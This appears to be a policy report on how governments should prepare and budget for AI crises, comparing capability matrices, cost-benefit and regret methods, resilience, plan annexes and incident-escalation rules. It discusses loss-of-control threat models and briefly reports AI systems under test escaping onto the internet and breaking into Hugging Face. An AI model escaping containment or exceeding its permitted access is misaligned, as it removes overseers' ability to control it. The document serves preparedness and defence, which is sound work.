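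The figures depend on how fast the raters' scenarios unfold. If the hospital agent took three months to cause shortages, an unprepared government could probably find its users and pass an emergency law, and D would change from 0 to 1. The library over-represents severe scenarios, so it may also over-represent fast ones, and the gaps would then be too high for milder crises. The figures also depend on the choice of 13 capabilities. Four of them are forms of containment, which are among the hardest things to arrange at short notice.

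Mengesha and colleagues also find that a loss-of-control scenario can require as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios require few. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 will work together only 28 per cent of the time. If it needs three, all three will work together 73 per cent of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities may effectively have none. They apply this conclusion to the new laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, in force in the European Union since August 2026 and in California since January, with New York to follow in January 2027. Those laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage.

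The all-or-nothing conclusion is too strong. The definition of "necessary" includes anything that another necessary measure depends on, so in a chain of 12 steps every step counts as necessary. The yes-or-no rating also doesn't account for partial success. A government that disconnected half the hospitals from the faulty agent would have failed to contain it but might have saved many lives. The finding is still a good reason to test a whole response together, because a government could improve 11 of the 12 steps and see little benefit.

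The number of indispensable capabilities per scenario also varied as much within classes as between them. One power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had none. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list lacks the relevant capability or an emergency response can't solve the problem. If variation within classes is this large, features such as whether an AI system is widespread may be more useful for planning than labels such as "cyber". This variation is also a reason for caution about averages from seven or eight scenarios per class.

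To check whether the scenarios are far-fetched, Mengesha and colleagues compared them with five possible versions of 2030 that the British government had published. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the five, and they conclude that the need for these capabilities holds despite the government's uncertainty about the future. But only about 14 per cent of the scenarios remain possible in "Slow Burn", a version with slow AI progress. The capabilities would mostly go unused in that future, although this year's progress makes it look unlikely.

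### How much of the stable ranking is built in

Under most of the rules, institutional mobilisation (getting the right organisations to act) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept. Only the decisive-only rule produced a clearly different order. Under that rule, cutting off deployed systems came first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 per cent.

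Some of this stability follows from the rules themselves. All five count a scenario only if the capability is at least partly effective in it, so no capability can score higher than the number of such scenarios. Any scenario that counts under "decisive only" or "do no harm" also counts under "no-regret", and any that counts under "worst case" also counts under "no substitute".

Suppose coordination is at least partly effective in 24 scenarios and a cut-off in 12. If half the scenarios in each group also meet a further condition, such as having no substitute, the scores are 12 and 6. The cut-off can overtake coordination only if its scenarios meet that condition at more than twice the rate. Most of the rules would therefore give the same order unless the capabilities differed greatly in their side effects or substitutes. The order changed under the one rule that set a higher threshold for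 effectiveness, as one would expect if much of the agreement came from the threshold the other rules shared.

The instructions to raters may also favor coordination. Raters are told to assume that later steps work, so they judge a coordinating body as if somebody could carry out its decisions. They must also assume that earlier steps are missing, which means they judge containment as if nobody had built the monitoring that would direct it. "Partly effective" is also a low standard for coordination, since getting the right people together would probably achieve something in any crisis.

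So the pilot gives some evidence that coordination is useful in many kinds of crisis, but little that it should come first whatever the government's strategy. A better test would compare rules with fewer conditions in common, including one that weighs each capability's cost against the harm it prevents. That would require budget figures, which the matrix doesn't include. The coordination measures that Mengesha and colleagues recommend are cheap, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. Governments would name a lead institution for each crisis class in advance and check that officials have working relationships with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

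Containment may deserve more attention than the ranking suggests. Cutting off deployed systems is decisive in 32 per cent of the 28 scenarios, or about nine. Only seven scenarios count as existential, so it must be decisive in at least two others. Yet Mengesha and colleagues report that four capabilities (containing computing hardware, models, deployed systems and infrastructure) are needed only in existential scenarios, once they subtract everything that global catastrophes require. The subtraction seems to leave out the other cases because it excludes national crises and because nobody had rated the severity of the cyber scenarios. The hospital example is one such case, where a cut-off could be decisive even though humanity is in no danger.

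### Whether comparison reveals neglected vulnerabilities

Comparing threats across domains reveals vulnerabilities that single-threat planning tends to neglect, but the pilot is better evidence of where to look for them than of how serious they are. The clearest candidate is containment, the ability to cut off an AI system. The pilot lists all four forms of containment as needs for loss of control and power concentration, three for cyberattacks, and none for biological attacks.

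Specialists had already noticed this gap within their own fields. The players in RAND's robot exercise, for example, wanted selective off-switches after considering a single scenario. Comparing the threats shows that the same missing capability matters in several classes. A cyber team might reasonably put cut-off powers low on its list because it has other ways to defend a network. A team planning for loss of control might put them first but be unable to justify the cost on its own. Without the comparison, neither team would know that one investment could serve both.

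Coordination is another candidate, for a different reason. Planners working on each specialist plan can assume that somebody else will bring the departments together, and they are unlikely to see this as a problem until they find the same assumption in all four plans.

The matrix is less useful for finding plans that depend on the same people. Mengesha and colleagues rate each scenario separately and assume a generally competent government, so two crisis plans could rely on the same 20 engineers and both look sound. They acknowledge that they measure what a crisis requires and that each country would need a separate audit of what it has. A simple first step would be to list beside each capability the team that would provide it, the team's size, and the other plans that rely on it. If an AI agent attacked hospitals during an epidemic, a team counted in both plans would be needed for both responses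 at once.

The method is weakest for power concentration. Raters imagine a well-meaning government deciding when to act, but in many of these scenarios the people in government are the threat. A president who is replacing officials with obedient AI systems would want the power to shut down other people's models. The side-effects rating includes the harm a shutdown does during the current crisis, but not the harm a later government could do by misusing the same power. For power-concentration threats, planners should rate each capability twice, once with the government as the defender and once with it as the attacker. Any power that looks dangerous in the second rating would need approval from a court or legislature.

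### Starting from the systems a crisis would damage

A second way to compare threats is to group them by what they damage. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, first published in 2018) sorts catastrophes by which critical systems they disrupt, how the disruption spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include a stable climate, working human bodies, food supply, health care and utilities. Disruption can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, and through human networks, such as air travel and the internet.

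Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios this way, including nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI. Their best example of a shared vulnerability is food. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war have unrelated causes, but each could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Asteroid specialists would naturally study deflection, but a planner comparing all three threats would see a reason to prepare to produce food without sunlight, which would help after any of them. Digital systems are another shared vulnerability, because both mistakes and deliberate attacks can disrupt them.

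Combinations of a system and a way of spreading that have no known examples are useful too, since they may point to catastrophes that nobody has yet imagined. Mengesha and colleagues are less likely to find these because they collect published scenarios. Avin and colleagues also examine failures of institutions. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Governments that want both AI growth and AI safety should check whether they have made the same people responsible for both.

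However, a list of damaged systems doesn't establish what a government has to do or how soon. It has no equivalent of the D rating, and only one of the eight scenarios is about AI. Power concentration would barely register, because a leader could escape every check on power without disrupting electricity or food supplies. Avin and colleagues also warn that a measure relevant to many risks isn't automatically a priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost still matter. The same is true of a measure with a high no-regret score.

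### Starting from common consequences

Britain's method is closer to this second approach. The Cabinet Office says officials choose a representative range of risks, rather than trying to list every possible one, that can serve as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning. Its *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, lists mass casualties and contaminated environments among the common consequences. The UK Government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with them.

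According to an official account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), evidence from expert groups helps to identify these common consequences, which officials then use to set planning assumptions. The Cabinet Office measures its 23 national response capabilities against the worst cases in those assumptions. It has also been assessing local emergency partnerships on subjects that include evacuation, telecoms failures, cyberattacks and excess deaths. Comparing the local results with national plans has already helped departments find gaps between the two.

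The main advantage of Britain's approach over the AI matrix is that it assesses capabilities the country actually has. Planning by consequence is also better suited to simultaneous emergencies. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* describes the aim as flexible capabilities for handling several events at once, a situation Mengesha and colleagues do not consider.

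But planning by consequence covers only the consequences that someone has listed. With the hospital agent, responders would have to find every copy and stop it, a task that doesn't arise in a flood or an ordinary power cut. If no scenario in the national assessment includes an AI system that keeps causing damage, the planning assumptions may leave this task out, and officials could pass every test of their existing capabilities without discovering that they can't do it.

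The approaches would work better together. Planners could use the critical-systems approach to find out that hospitals depend on the same purchasing software, the common-consequences approach to plan for the shortages it could cause, and the capability matrix to check whether anyone could switch the software off in time. Mengesha and colleagues think Britain's national capabilities assessment is the obvious place to add AI scenarios, since the staff and procedures already exist. They could not find a body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

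## Dividing the budget between shared and AI-specific capabilities

A capability that would help in many scenarios does not necessarily deserve the most money, because the decision also depends on how much harm it would prevent and what it would cost. Suppose a finance ministry can afford either a larger emergency reserve, which would help a little in almost any crisis, or a team that can find and cut off a runaway AI model, which would help a lot in a few. The choice depends on how likely those few crises are, which experts dispute, and on how much the team could do.

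### What a capability is worth

Officials can estimate a capability's value with a short sum. They multiply each scenario's expected yearly loss by the share of it that the capability would prevent, then add the results for every scenario in which the capability works:

Yearly value = Σ (probability × loss × share of loss prevented)

Shared capabilities are valuable because they prevent a small share of the loss in many scenarios, whereas AI-specific capabilities prevent a large share of the loss in a few.

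The numbers in this example are invented. Three crisis classes have expected yearly losses of £0.2 billion, £0.5 billion and £1.0 billion. A fourth would cost £1,000 billion if it occurred. Some experts put its probability at 0.2 per cent a year, while sceptics put it at 0.02 per cent. The government can buy one of two options, each costing £100 million a year. The shared option prevents 10 per cent of the losses in the first three classes and 2 per cent in the fourth. The specific option prevents 15 per cent of the losses in the fourth class and none in the others.

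| | Fourth crisis at 0.2% a year | Fourth crisis at 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss from the fourth crisis | £2 billion | £200 million |
| Value of the shared option | £210 million | £174 million |
| Value of the specific option | £300 million | £30 million |

The shared option is worth at least £170 million on either view, which is 10 per cent of the £1.7 billion expected from the first three classes. The fourth class adds only £40 million at the higher probability or £4 million at the lower one. The specific option's value changes in proportion to the disputed probability, so it is nine-tenths lower at the lower one. The two options are worth the same when the probability of a crisis in the fourth class is about 0.13 per cent a year, or roughly 1 in 765.

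The result is just as sensitive to how well the specific option works. If it prevented 10 per cent of the loss instead of 15, it would be worth £200 million at the higher probability, and the shared option would be slightly better at both probabilities. A realistic test of the cut-off team could therefore settle the choice without months of argument about the probability of a loss of control.

### Choosing when the probability is in dispute

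If officials can't agree on a probability, they can compare the options by regret, which is the value a government gives up by choosing an option that turns out not to be the best one. If the government buys the shared option and the higher probability is right, its regret is £300 million minus £210 million, or £90 million. If it buys the specific option and the sceptics are right, its regret is £144 million. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should buy the shared option.

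If funding part of an option gives the same proportion of its benefit, splitting the money between the two does better than choosing one. Spending about 62 per cent on the shared option and 38 per cent on the specific one limits the regret to about £55 million whichever view is right. This is the basic argument for splitting a budget under deep uncertainty, though many capabilities are of little use when half built.

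The regret rule spares officials from having to say which view is more likely, but they still have to decide which views to take seriously, and that decision can change which option they buy. If the highest credible estimate were 0.25 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the largest regret from buying the shared option would rise to £155 million, and officials following the rule would buy the specific one. An agency that wants money for AI could therefore get it by finding one respectable expert with a slightly higher estimate.

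Officials willing to weigh the two views can also check the result by comparing the options' average values. In this example, the specific option has the higher average value only if they are more than about 62 per cent confident in the higher probability. An official who is evenly divided, or who leans only slightly towards the higher figure, should choose the shared option.

### Working backwards from the cost

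Break-even analysis works out how likely, or how damaging, a crisis would have to be for a measure's benefits to justify its cost. Jackson and Frelinger (2025) apply this approach to AI prevention, mitigation and response in their RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*.

In the example above, the specific option costs £100 million a year and would prevent £150 billion of the loss if the fourth crisis happened. It pays for itself if the probability of that crisis is at least 0.067 per cent a year, or 1 in 1,500. The shared option pays for itself even if the fourth crisis is impossible. Above 0.067 per cent, both are worth buying, and the ministry has to choose only because its budget is too small. A ministry that accepts the higher probability should ask for £200 million to fund both.

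RAND has also applied break-even analysis to research. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) examines whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about costs and about AI's risks and benefits. To illustrate the method, a hypothetical $10 billion programme whose only benefit is a lower chance of a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if it reduces that chance by one percentage point over its lifetime. For a $100 billion disaster, the required reduction is ten points, which is a demanding target for research. If more trustworthy AI is also worth $4 billion to ordinary users, preventing disasters has to recover only the remaining $6 billion, and the threshold for the $1 trillion disaster falls to 0.6 points.

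A threshold is easier to debate than a forecast, because people who disagree about the probability can often agree on whether it is above or below a given level. However, the method becomes too permissive when the possible loss is enormous. If the fourth crisis cost a thousand times as much, the specific option would break even at a probability below one in a million a year. Almost any proposal that claims to reduce the risk of extinction would then pass, including useless ones, unless officials also asked for evidence that the measure works.

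Such evidence is scarce. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey of 24 American experts, who considered 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over the rounds. The survey was mainly about laws and policies, and it came before this year's incidents, so it is weak evidence of how well an emergency team would perform. Still, it is a reason not to assume that funding a measure will be enough to put it in place.

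The losses are uncertain too, even for familiar crises. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the costs of cyberattacks are difficult to estimate, although a single incident can cost businesses millions of dollars. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would have no stake in a ministry's budget, but they would be less help with power concentration, where the main loss is political freedom, which nobody insures.

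The total budget may matter more than its division. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified in most of the cases modelled, even without valuing the welfare of future generations. Jones starts from what people already pay for safety. A society that values a life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent chance of one person's death, which is more than yearly US output per person (Stanford GSB, 2026). Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to slow Covid-19 at the height of the pandemic.

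For Britain, 1 per cent of GDP would be roughly £30 billion a year, about 150 times the combined cost of the two options in the example. Jones's result depends on how effective the spending is, and it covers every way of reducing the risk, including prevention. It is a good argument against treating the preparedness budget as fixed at £100 million, but it is no reason to think that an emergency team could usefully spend billions.

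### Why capabilities can't be valued one at a time

The simple sum treats each capability as if it worked alone, but some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 at once. If each is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all 12 work is only 28 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, a government would need each capability to be about 99 per cent reliable.

Making one of the 12 completely reliable raises the chance of a full response from 28 to 31 per cent. Once the other 11 are completely reliable, doing the same for the last one raises the chance from 90 to 100 per cent. Each improvement adds more than the one before, so a government that spreads its money across every plan, improving each a little, may get little from any of them.

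Suppose two equally serious crises each need their own 12 capabilities, each capability has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the government can afford to make 12 of the 24 fully reliable. If it improves six for each crisis, it has a 53 per cent chance of a full response to either. If it improves all 12 for one crisis, it has a 100 per cent chance of a full response to that crisis and a 28 per cent chance for the other, an average of 64 per cent.

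Now suppose that six of the capabilities are common to both crises. The government can perfect those six first, which raises the chance of a full response to 53 per cent in each crisis at half the cost. If it spends the rest of the money completing the set for one crisis, the average rises to 77 per cent. Splitting that money evenly between the two crises would give 73 per cent. On this calculation, it is better to buy the shared capabilities first and then complete the set for one crisis.

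These figures assume that the capabilities fail independently and that an incomplete response is worthless, and neither assumption is quite true. If one well-run agency is responsible for all 12 capabilities, they may tend to be ready or unready together, and the chance of a full response could be much closer to 90 per cent than to 28. A partial response may also save lives. Both corrections weaken the case for concentrating the money but don't remove it.

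The dependence between capabilities also affects the values in the first example. The specific option's 15 per cent presumably assumes that someone has the authority to send in the cut-off team and that its communications work. If those shared arrangements work only half the time, the specific option is worth £150 million at the higher probability, less than the shared option.

A different problem arises when measures are expensive enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't decide whether to avert each one by looking only at the costs and benefits of averting that one. Its model has independent catastrophes that would each destroy part of the society's consumption, and projects that would each avert one of them at a permanent cost.

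Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert one catastrophe by itself, and c the share it would actually cost. The usual test is whether w is greater than c. Martin and Pindyck found that a project has to pass this test to be worth doing, but that passing is not enough. On one common assumption about how much less an extra pound matters to richer people, the benefit of a project is B = w/(1 − w) and its cost is K = c/(1 − c). The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of:

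(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The benefits add up, but the costs multiply. With three identical catastrophes, each with w = 20 per cent and c = 15 per cent, B is 0.25 and K is about 0.176:

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.000 |
| One | 1.25 ÷ 1.176 | 1.063 |
| Two | 1.50 ÷ 1.384 | 1.084 |
| Three | 1.75 ÷ 1.628 | 1.075 |

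Each project is worth doing on its own, since people would pay 20 per cent for something that costs 15. Yet the society does best by averting two of the catastrophes and living with the third. After paying for two projects, people are much poorer, so giving up another 15 per cent hurts them more than it did the first time.

This result matters less for emergency teams and warning systems than for expensive prevention. A £100 million capability costs about 0.003 per cent of Britain's GDP, so even dozens of them would not make the country noticeably poorer. Officials can add up the values of such capabilities as usual, provided they allow for those that depend on one another. Martin and Pindyck's warning applies to measures such as keeping the most capable AI systems out of the economy for years. A government considering several measures that costly, against AI, pandemics and climate change,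 would have to evaluate them together.

### The case for general resilience

Some researchers would put most of the money into helping society withstand AI's harms. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as it becomes cheaper to build a model with a given dangerous capability, more developers can do it, and restricting access to all the resulting models becomes harder. Governments therefore also need to reduce the harm that follows once a capability is widely available. They can make harmful use less likely, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. Against AI-enabled hacking, for example, a hospital can fix flaws in its software, detect intrusions early and keep backups.

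*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) bases its case for resilience on the expectation that AI accidents will become normal. Most of the accidents in Jackson and Frelinger's earlier work would fall well below a national catastrophe, with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more, but enough of them could still add up to large losses. In the sum above, these are scenarios with moderate losses and high probabilities, where shared capabilities do best.

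Resilience is attractive when the threat is unclear. Most resilience measures work even if no one knows who or what caused an incident, a question that held up the players in RAND's exercises. Many also have other uses. Better biosecurity would help against natural diseases even if AI never contributes to an attack, just as many steps taken after September 2001 proved useful in emergencies unrelated to terrorism.

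Jackson adds that resilience could be an economic advantage. In one illustration, two countries get the same benefits from advanced AI, but the latecomer's losses from accidents are 5 per cent lower. The latecomer eventually overtakes the leader because the small saving recurs every year. The numbers are notional and the costs stay constant, so the illustration shows how savings accumulate but isn't evidence that any particular country would win. It suggests that a finance ministry should count the everyday savings from resilience as well as the losses it prevents in a crisis.

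Some of the most useful measures are fallbacks that work without AI, such as manual controls for a power grid or a second way for emergency services to communicate. These fallbacks cost money to maintain and need people who still know how to use them. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if governments or employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. A reserve of such workers would be a shared capability, since a power engineer is useful after a storm, a cyberattack or an AI failure.

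Private companies will not pay for enough resilience themselves. After the September 2001 attacks, researchers worried that firms would spend too little on protection because a failure at a less careful firm in the same network could still disrupt them. Jackson expects the same weakest-link problem with AI. Public money therefore does the most good when it funds protections that help everyone connected to a system but that no single company has reason to buy.

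The main objection is that general resilience does little against the worst cases. Backups let a hospital recover once an attack ends, but they help less against an agent that keeps attacking, and not at all if nobody is left to restore the system. In the example, the fourth crisis accounts for more than half of expected losses at the higher probability and about a tenth at the lower one. A government that buys only resilience is implicitly assuming that the probability is close to the lower one.

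Jackson sets the most extreme scenarios aside, while cautioning against ignoring them, so the paper can't answer this objection. But the objection is stronger for loss of control than for biological attacks. In a severe AI-enabled pandemic, resilience would be essential early on, before other responses became available. Protective equipment and hospital capacity might be among the few things that helped in the first weeks, whatever the pathogen's origin.

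It is also unclear whether AI-specific capabilities would do much better. iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of a RAND study, describes serious problems with emergency tools for stopping a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. The study considers it unfeasible to physically disconnect the internet, which would mean cutting more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Programs designed to compete with a rogue AI for computing power might lose to it, and programs designed to hunt it down would need so much autonomy that they could become dangerous themselves. The study concludes that prevention is far more viable than any response once a crisis has begun.

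If that is right, 15 per cent may be too optimistic for a specific option that starts only once an AI has spread around the world. A team that can act in the first hours, while the system is still on a few servers, has a better chance. Even this is difficult today because, as Jackson points out, the design of data centres makes it hard to pick out one customer's misbehaving AI. Jackson recommends investing in ways to shut it down selectively. So an advocate of general resilience also wants at least one highly specific capability, which suggests that the two sides disagree more about how much to spend on each kind of capability than about what to buy.

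### What voters reward

Governments may underfund both kinds of capability for political reasons. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with US presidential election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

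The estimate concerns natural disasters in one country, where the same places flood repeatedly and engineers know how to protect them, so a return of 15 to 1 is not a reasonable estimate for a team that handles escaped AI models. The political incentive probably does apply to AI crises, because voters can see a relief payment but not an attack that failed. Mukunda (2026), in *Americans are better preppers than their government*, argues that protection against disaster is worth the money even though it may be expensive, but a politician who funds it this year may get no credit before the next election.

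Governments probably have the least incentive to fund AI-specific capabilities. Emergency reserves and public warnings are used in ordinary storms, so voters and local officials come to depend on them and complain about cuts. A team kept ready to cut off AI systems looks wasteful if it is never called, and its only defenders may be the people who work in it. Priorities can reverse after a frightening incident, as they did when most American grants for first responders went to terrorism programmes. A minister would then find it easy to fund preparations for similar incidents but hard to fund anything else.

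A legislature could fund AI-specific capabilities for several years at a time, so that they aren't cut after a year without a crisis. It could also require agencies to publish what they were able to do in exercises. Agencies could give specialists regular work between crises. For example, a team that investigates small AI failures every month stays in practice and has results to show when the ministry looks for savings.

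### Splitting the money

The right split depends on what the next £100 million would buy, and shared capabilities usually have diminishing returns. In the earlier example, if the government has already bought the shared option, spending a second £100 million on shared capabilities might prevent another 4 per cent of the losses in the first three classes and 0.8 per cent in the fourth. The specific option would still have its original value.

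| Next £100 million a year | Value at 0.2% | Value at 0.02% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shared capabilities | £84 million | £70 million | £216 million |
| The specific option | £300 million | £30 million | £40 million |

The regret rule now favours the specific option, even though nothing about the fourth crisis has changed. The break-even probability for choosing it has fallen from 0.13 to about 0.05 per cent a year. More shared spending would not cover its cost, whichever probability estimate is right. The government could also leave the money unspent, but it would then forgo a net gain of £200 million if the higher probability is right, whereas buying the specific option would lose a net £70 million if the sceptics are right.

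It is therefore reasonable for governments to fund shared capabilities for as long as the next pound prevents more than a pound of loss on the sceptical view of AI catastrophe. They should then fund AI-specific responses one at a time, completing each before starting another. Containment is the best candidate to fund first, since the pilot study found a need for it in three of the four crisis classes. If the budget is too small for both steps, governments should put shared capabilities first, apart from cheap AI-specific measures such as naming who would order a shutdown.

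The rule doesn't set a fixed percentage, because countries already have different capabilities. A country with weak hospitals and unreliable emergency communications may be able to spend usefully on shared capabilities for years. Britain and the United States already have large emergency services and cyber agencies, but little that could contain an escaped model. They should put a larger share of new spending into AI-specific capabilities than the historical cases alone would suggest.

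More money should go to AI-specific capabilities if credible estimates of a severe crisis rise above the break-even point, or if a realistic test shows that containment works better than expected. If containment fails the test, money should move to prevention or general resilience, unless the failure is cheap to fix. Long lead times are also a reason to start early. Off-switches built into robots and vehicles, for example, take years to spread, so a government that waits until the probability of a crisis is clear could find that they aren't in place when it needs them.

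In writing about the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers policies that have some benefit even if the feared risk proves unlikely, and that avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. These two tests are also useful for choosing among specific measures. A team that investigates AI failures easily passes both. A minister's power to switch off any AI system passes the first, but it could cause losses in a power-concentration crisis, and those losses should be subtracted in the sum. If the government can't limit that power through a court or legislature, it may do better to spend the money elsewhere.

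## Writing the plan: a common core with AI-specific annexes

A written plan should settle before a crisis who may send in a team to cut off a runaway model, because the team can achieve little if nobody knows who has that authority. Emergency plans usually consist of a base plan for every emergency and annexes for particular threats. This format suits AI crises well as long as the annexes stay few and short. Loss of control needs a new annex, while AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks mostly need additions to existing annexes.

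### What goes in the core

FEMA's planning guide, last revised in September 2021, describes a format with three layers. The base plan outlines how the jurisdiction manages emergencies. Functional annexes each cover one job, such as communications or damage assessment, and list the organisations that do it, with their resources and legal authority. Threat annexes contain only what is unique to one kind of emergency. For example, a functional annex might explain how a town gets help from its neighbours, and the pandemic annex would add that the neighbours may have nothing to spare.

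A threat annex should not repeat anything a functional annex already covers. If the cyber annex and the loss-of-control annex each had their own instructions for warning the public, someone would eventually update one and forget the other.

FEMA also separates plans, which set out what has to happen, from procedures, which explain how to do it. This is useful for AI because methods of isolating a model will change with the hardware. Engineers can revise a procedure every few months, whereas a change to the plan may need a minister's approval.

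For AI crises, the core should cover a lead body, warning, escalation, public communication, continuity of services and restoration. Existing plans cover most of these, but some details need changing.

The plan should name the body that leads while the cause is unknown, and the evidence that would make it hand over to another. Without this rule, Britain's cyber centre and its AI Security Institute could each wait for the other. The lead body also needs one telephone number that reaches a person with authority at any hour.

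Public communication is harder when anyone can fake a video of a minister. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned in early 2026 that people increasingly use AI after terrorist attacks and similar events to spread disinformation and incite violence. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the centre wants a dedicated AI crisis strategy to deal with this. But fakes can follow a flood as easily as a cyberattack, so remedies such as a trusted channel for confirming official messages belong in the common core.

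Continuity plans should cover the sudden loss of an AI service, including when the government orders the shutdown. A hospital that relies on a model needs the same fallback whether an attack, a fault or a government order has made the model unavailable. The plans should also state who decides that it is safe to reconnect the service, and on what evidence.

### When a threat needs its own annex

Planners can decide whether a threat needs an annex by asking whether it involves a different detector, a different legal power, different experts, or a response too fast for the core plan. Any one of these justifies writing something down, but it justifies a new annex only if no existing annex covers it.

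| Crisis class | Different detector? | Different legal power? | Different experts? | Too fast for the core? | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | No. Victims and cyber agencies usually notice first | Partly. Officials may need an AI company's records | Partly. Cyber responders need help from model specialists | Sometimes | A few pages in the cyber annex |
| AI-enabled biological attack | Partly. An AI company may see signs before any hospital does | Partly. Health law covers quarantine but perhaps not AI records | Partly. Health agencies need help from model specialists | Rarely. Most outbreaks take days or weeks to spread | A few pages in the pandemic annex |
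| Loss of control | Yes. The developer or a cloud company | Yes. A power to isolate or shut down an AI system | Yes. People who know how the model works | Often | A new annex |
| Power concentration | Yes. Courts, legislators, journalists and whistleblowers | Yes. Powers that the executive does not control | Yes. Constitutional lawyers, auditors and election officials | It varies | A separate plan, which a legislature or court keeps |

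The answers for cyberattacks could change. If AI agents begin to attack faster than officials can meet, the cyber annex will need steps that responders can take without asking for approval. That still wouldn't require a new annex, because the same agency would take them.

Power concentration doesn't fit the annex format at all, because the executive controls any annex to its own plan. The nearest existing model is continuity-of-government planning, which FEMA describes as preserving or rebuilding constitutional, legislative and administrative responsibilities. But those plans prepare for an incident that disables a government, and would need rewriting for a government that abuses its powers.

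### Deciding how serious an incident is

The core needs a common way to rate incidents, so that a duty officer knows whether to send an email or wake a minister. The United States has had a six-level scale for cyber incidents since 2016. Level 0 is an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, and levels 1 to 5 are low, medium, high, severe and emergency. The level depends on how likely the incident is to affect public safety, national security, the economy and similar interests. At level 3, a demonstrable effect is likely, and agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response. Level 5 is for imminent threats to wide-scale essential services, government stability or people's lives.

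In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a different method for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. Officials work through eight criteria in order and reach one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. They first check that AI helped cause the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. Three kinds of incident then lead straight to escalation, whatever the harm so far: AI assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

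An invented incident shows how the two methods differ:

| When | What officials know | US cyber scale | Gomez and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10 p.m. | An AI company's agent has copied itself to rented servers abroad. Nobody has reported any damage | 1 or 2 | Escalate, because the developer has lost control |
| Sunday, noon | The agent has broken into two companies that supply hospitals | 3 | Escalate, and look for earlier incidents with the same cause |
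| Monday morning | Hospitals in three countries are turning patients away | 4 | Severity and spread would now justify escalation by themselves |
| Tuesday | Power and water systems are failing and lives are in immediate danger | 5 | Escalate |
| The following Monday | Services are back, but nobody can confirm that every copy is gone | 2 or 3 | Keep the case open until control is certain |

The methods differ most on Saturday night, when it is easiest to act. The American scale requires officials to judge the likely effects when they know least about them, while the immediate-escalation rule requires only one fact. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea for this rule from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A national plan could use a few such facts to start the response and a severity scale to decide how large it should become.

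A rule about loss of developer control will cause false alarms. In one of the summer's incidents, AI systems under test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, to get information they needed, according to an article in PoliticsHome. The rule would probably have sent that case straight to the top category, although it never became a crisis. The first step should therefore be easy, such as calling three or four specialists, so that officials don't learn to ignore the rule.

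Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is reasonable for a system that coordinates responses to AI incidents between countries, but it would be a poor rule for a national plan. In RAND's exercise, officials took a week to learn that AI agents were behind the attack. Suspicion of AI involvement should be enough to call in AI specialists, and the core response should start whatever the cause.

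Another discarded case involved a user who carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged their violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case failed the first criterion because AI was not a cause of the attack, but a national plan should still treat it as a warning.

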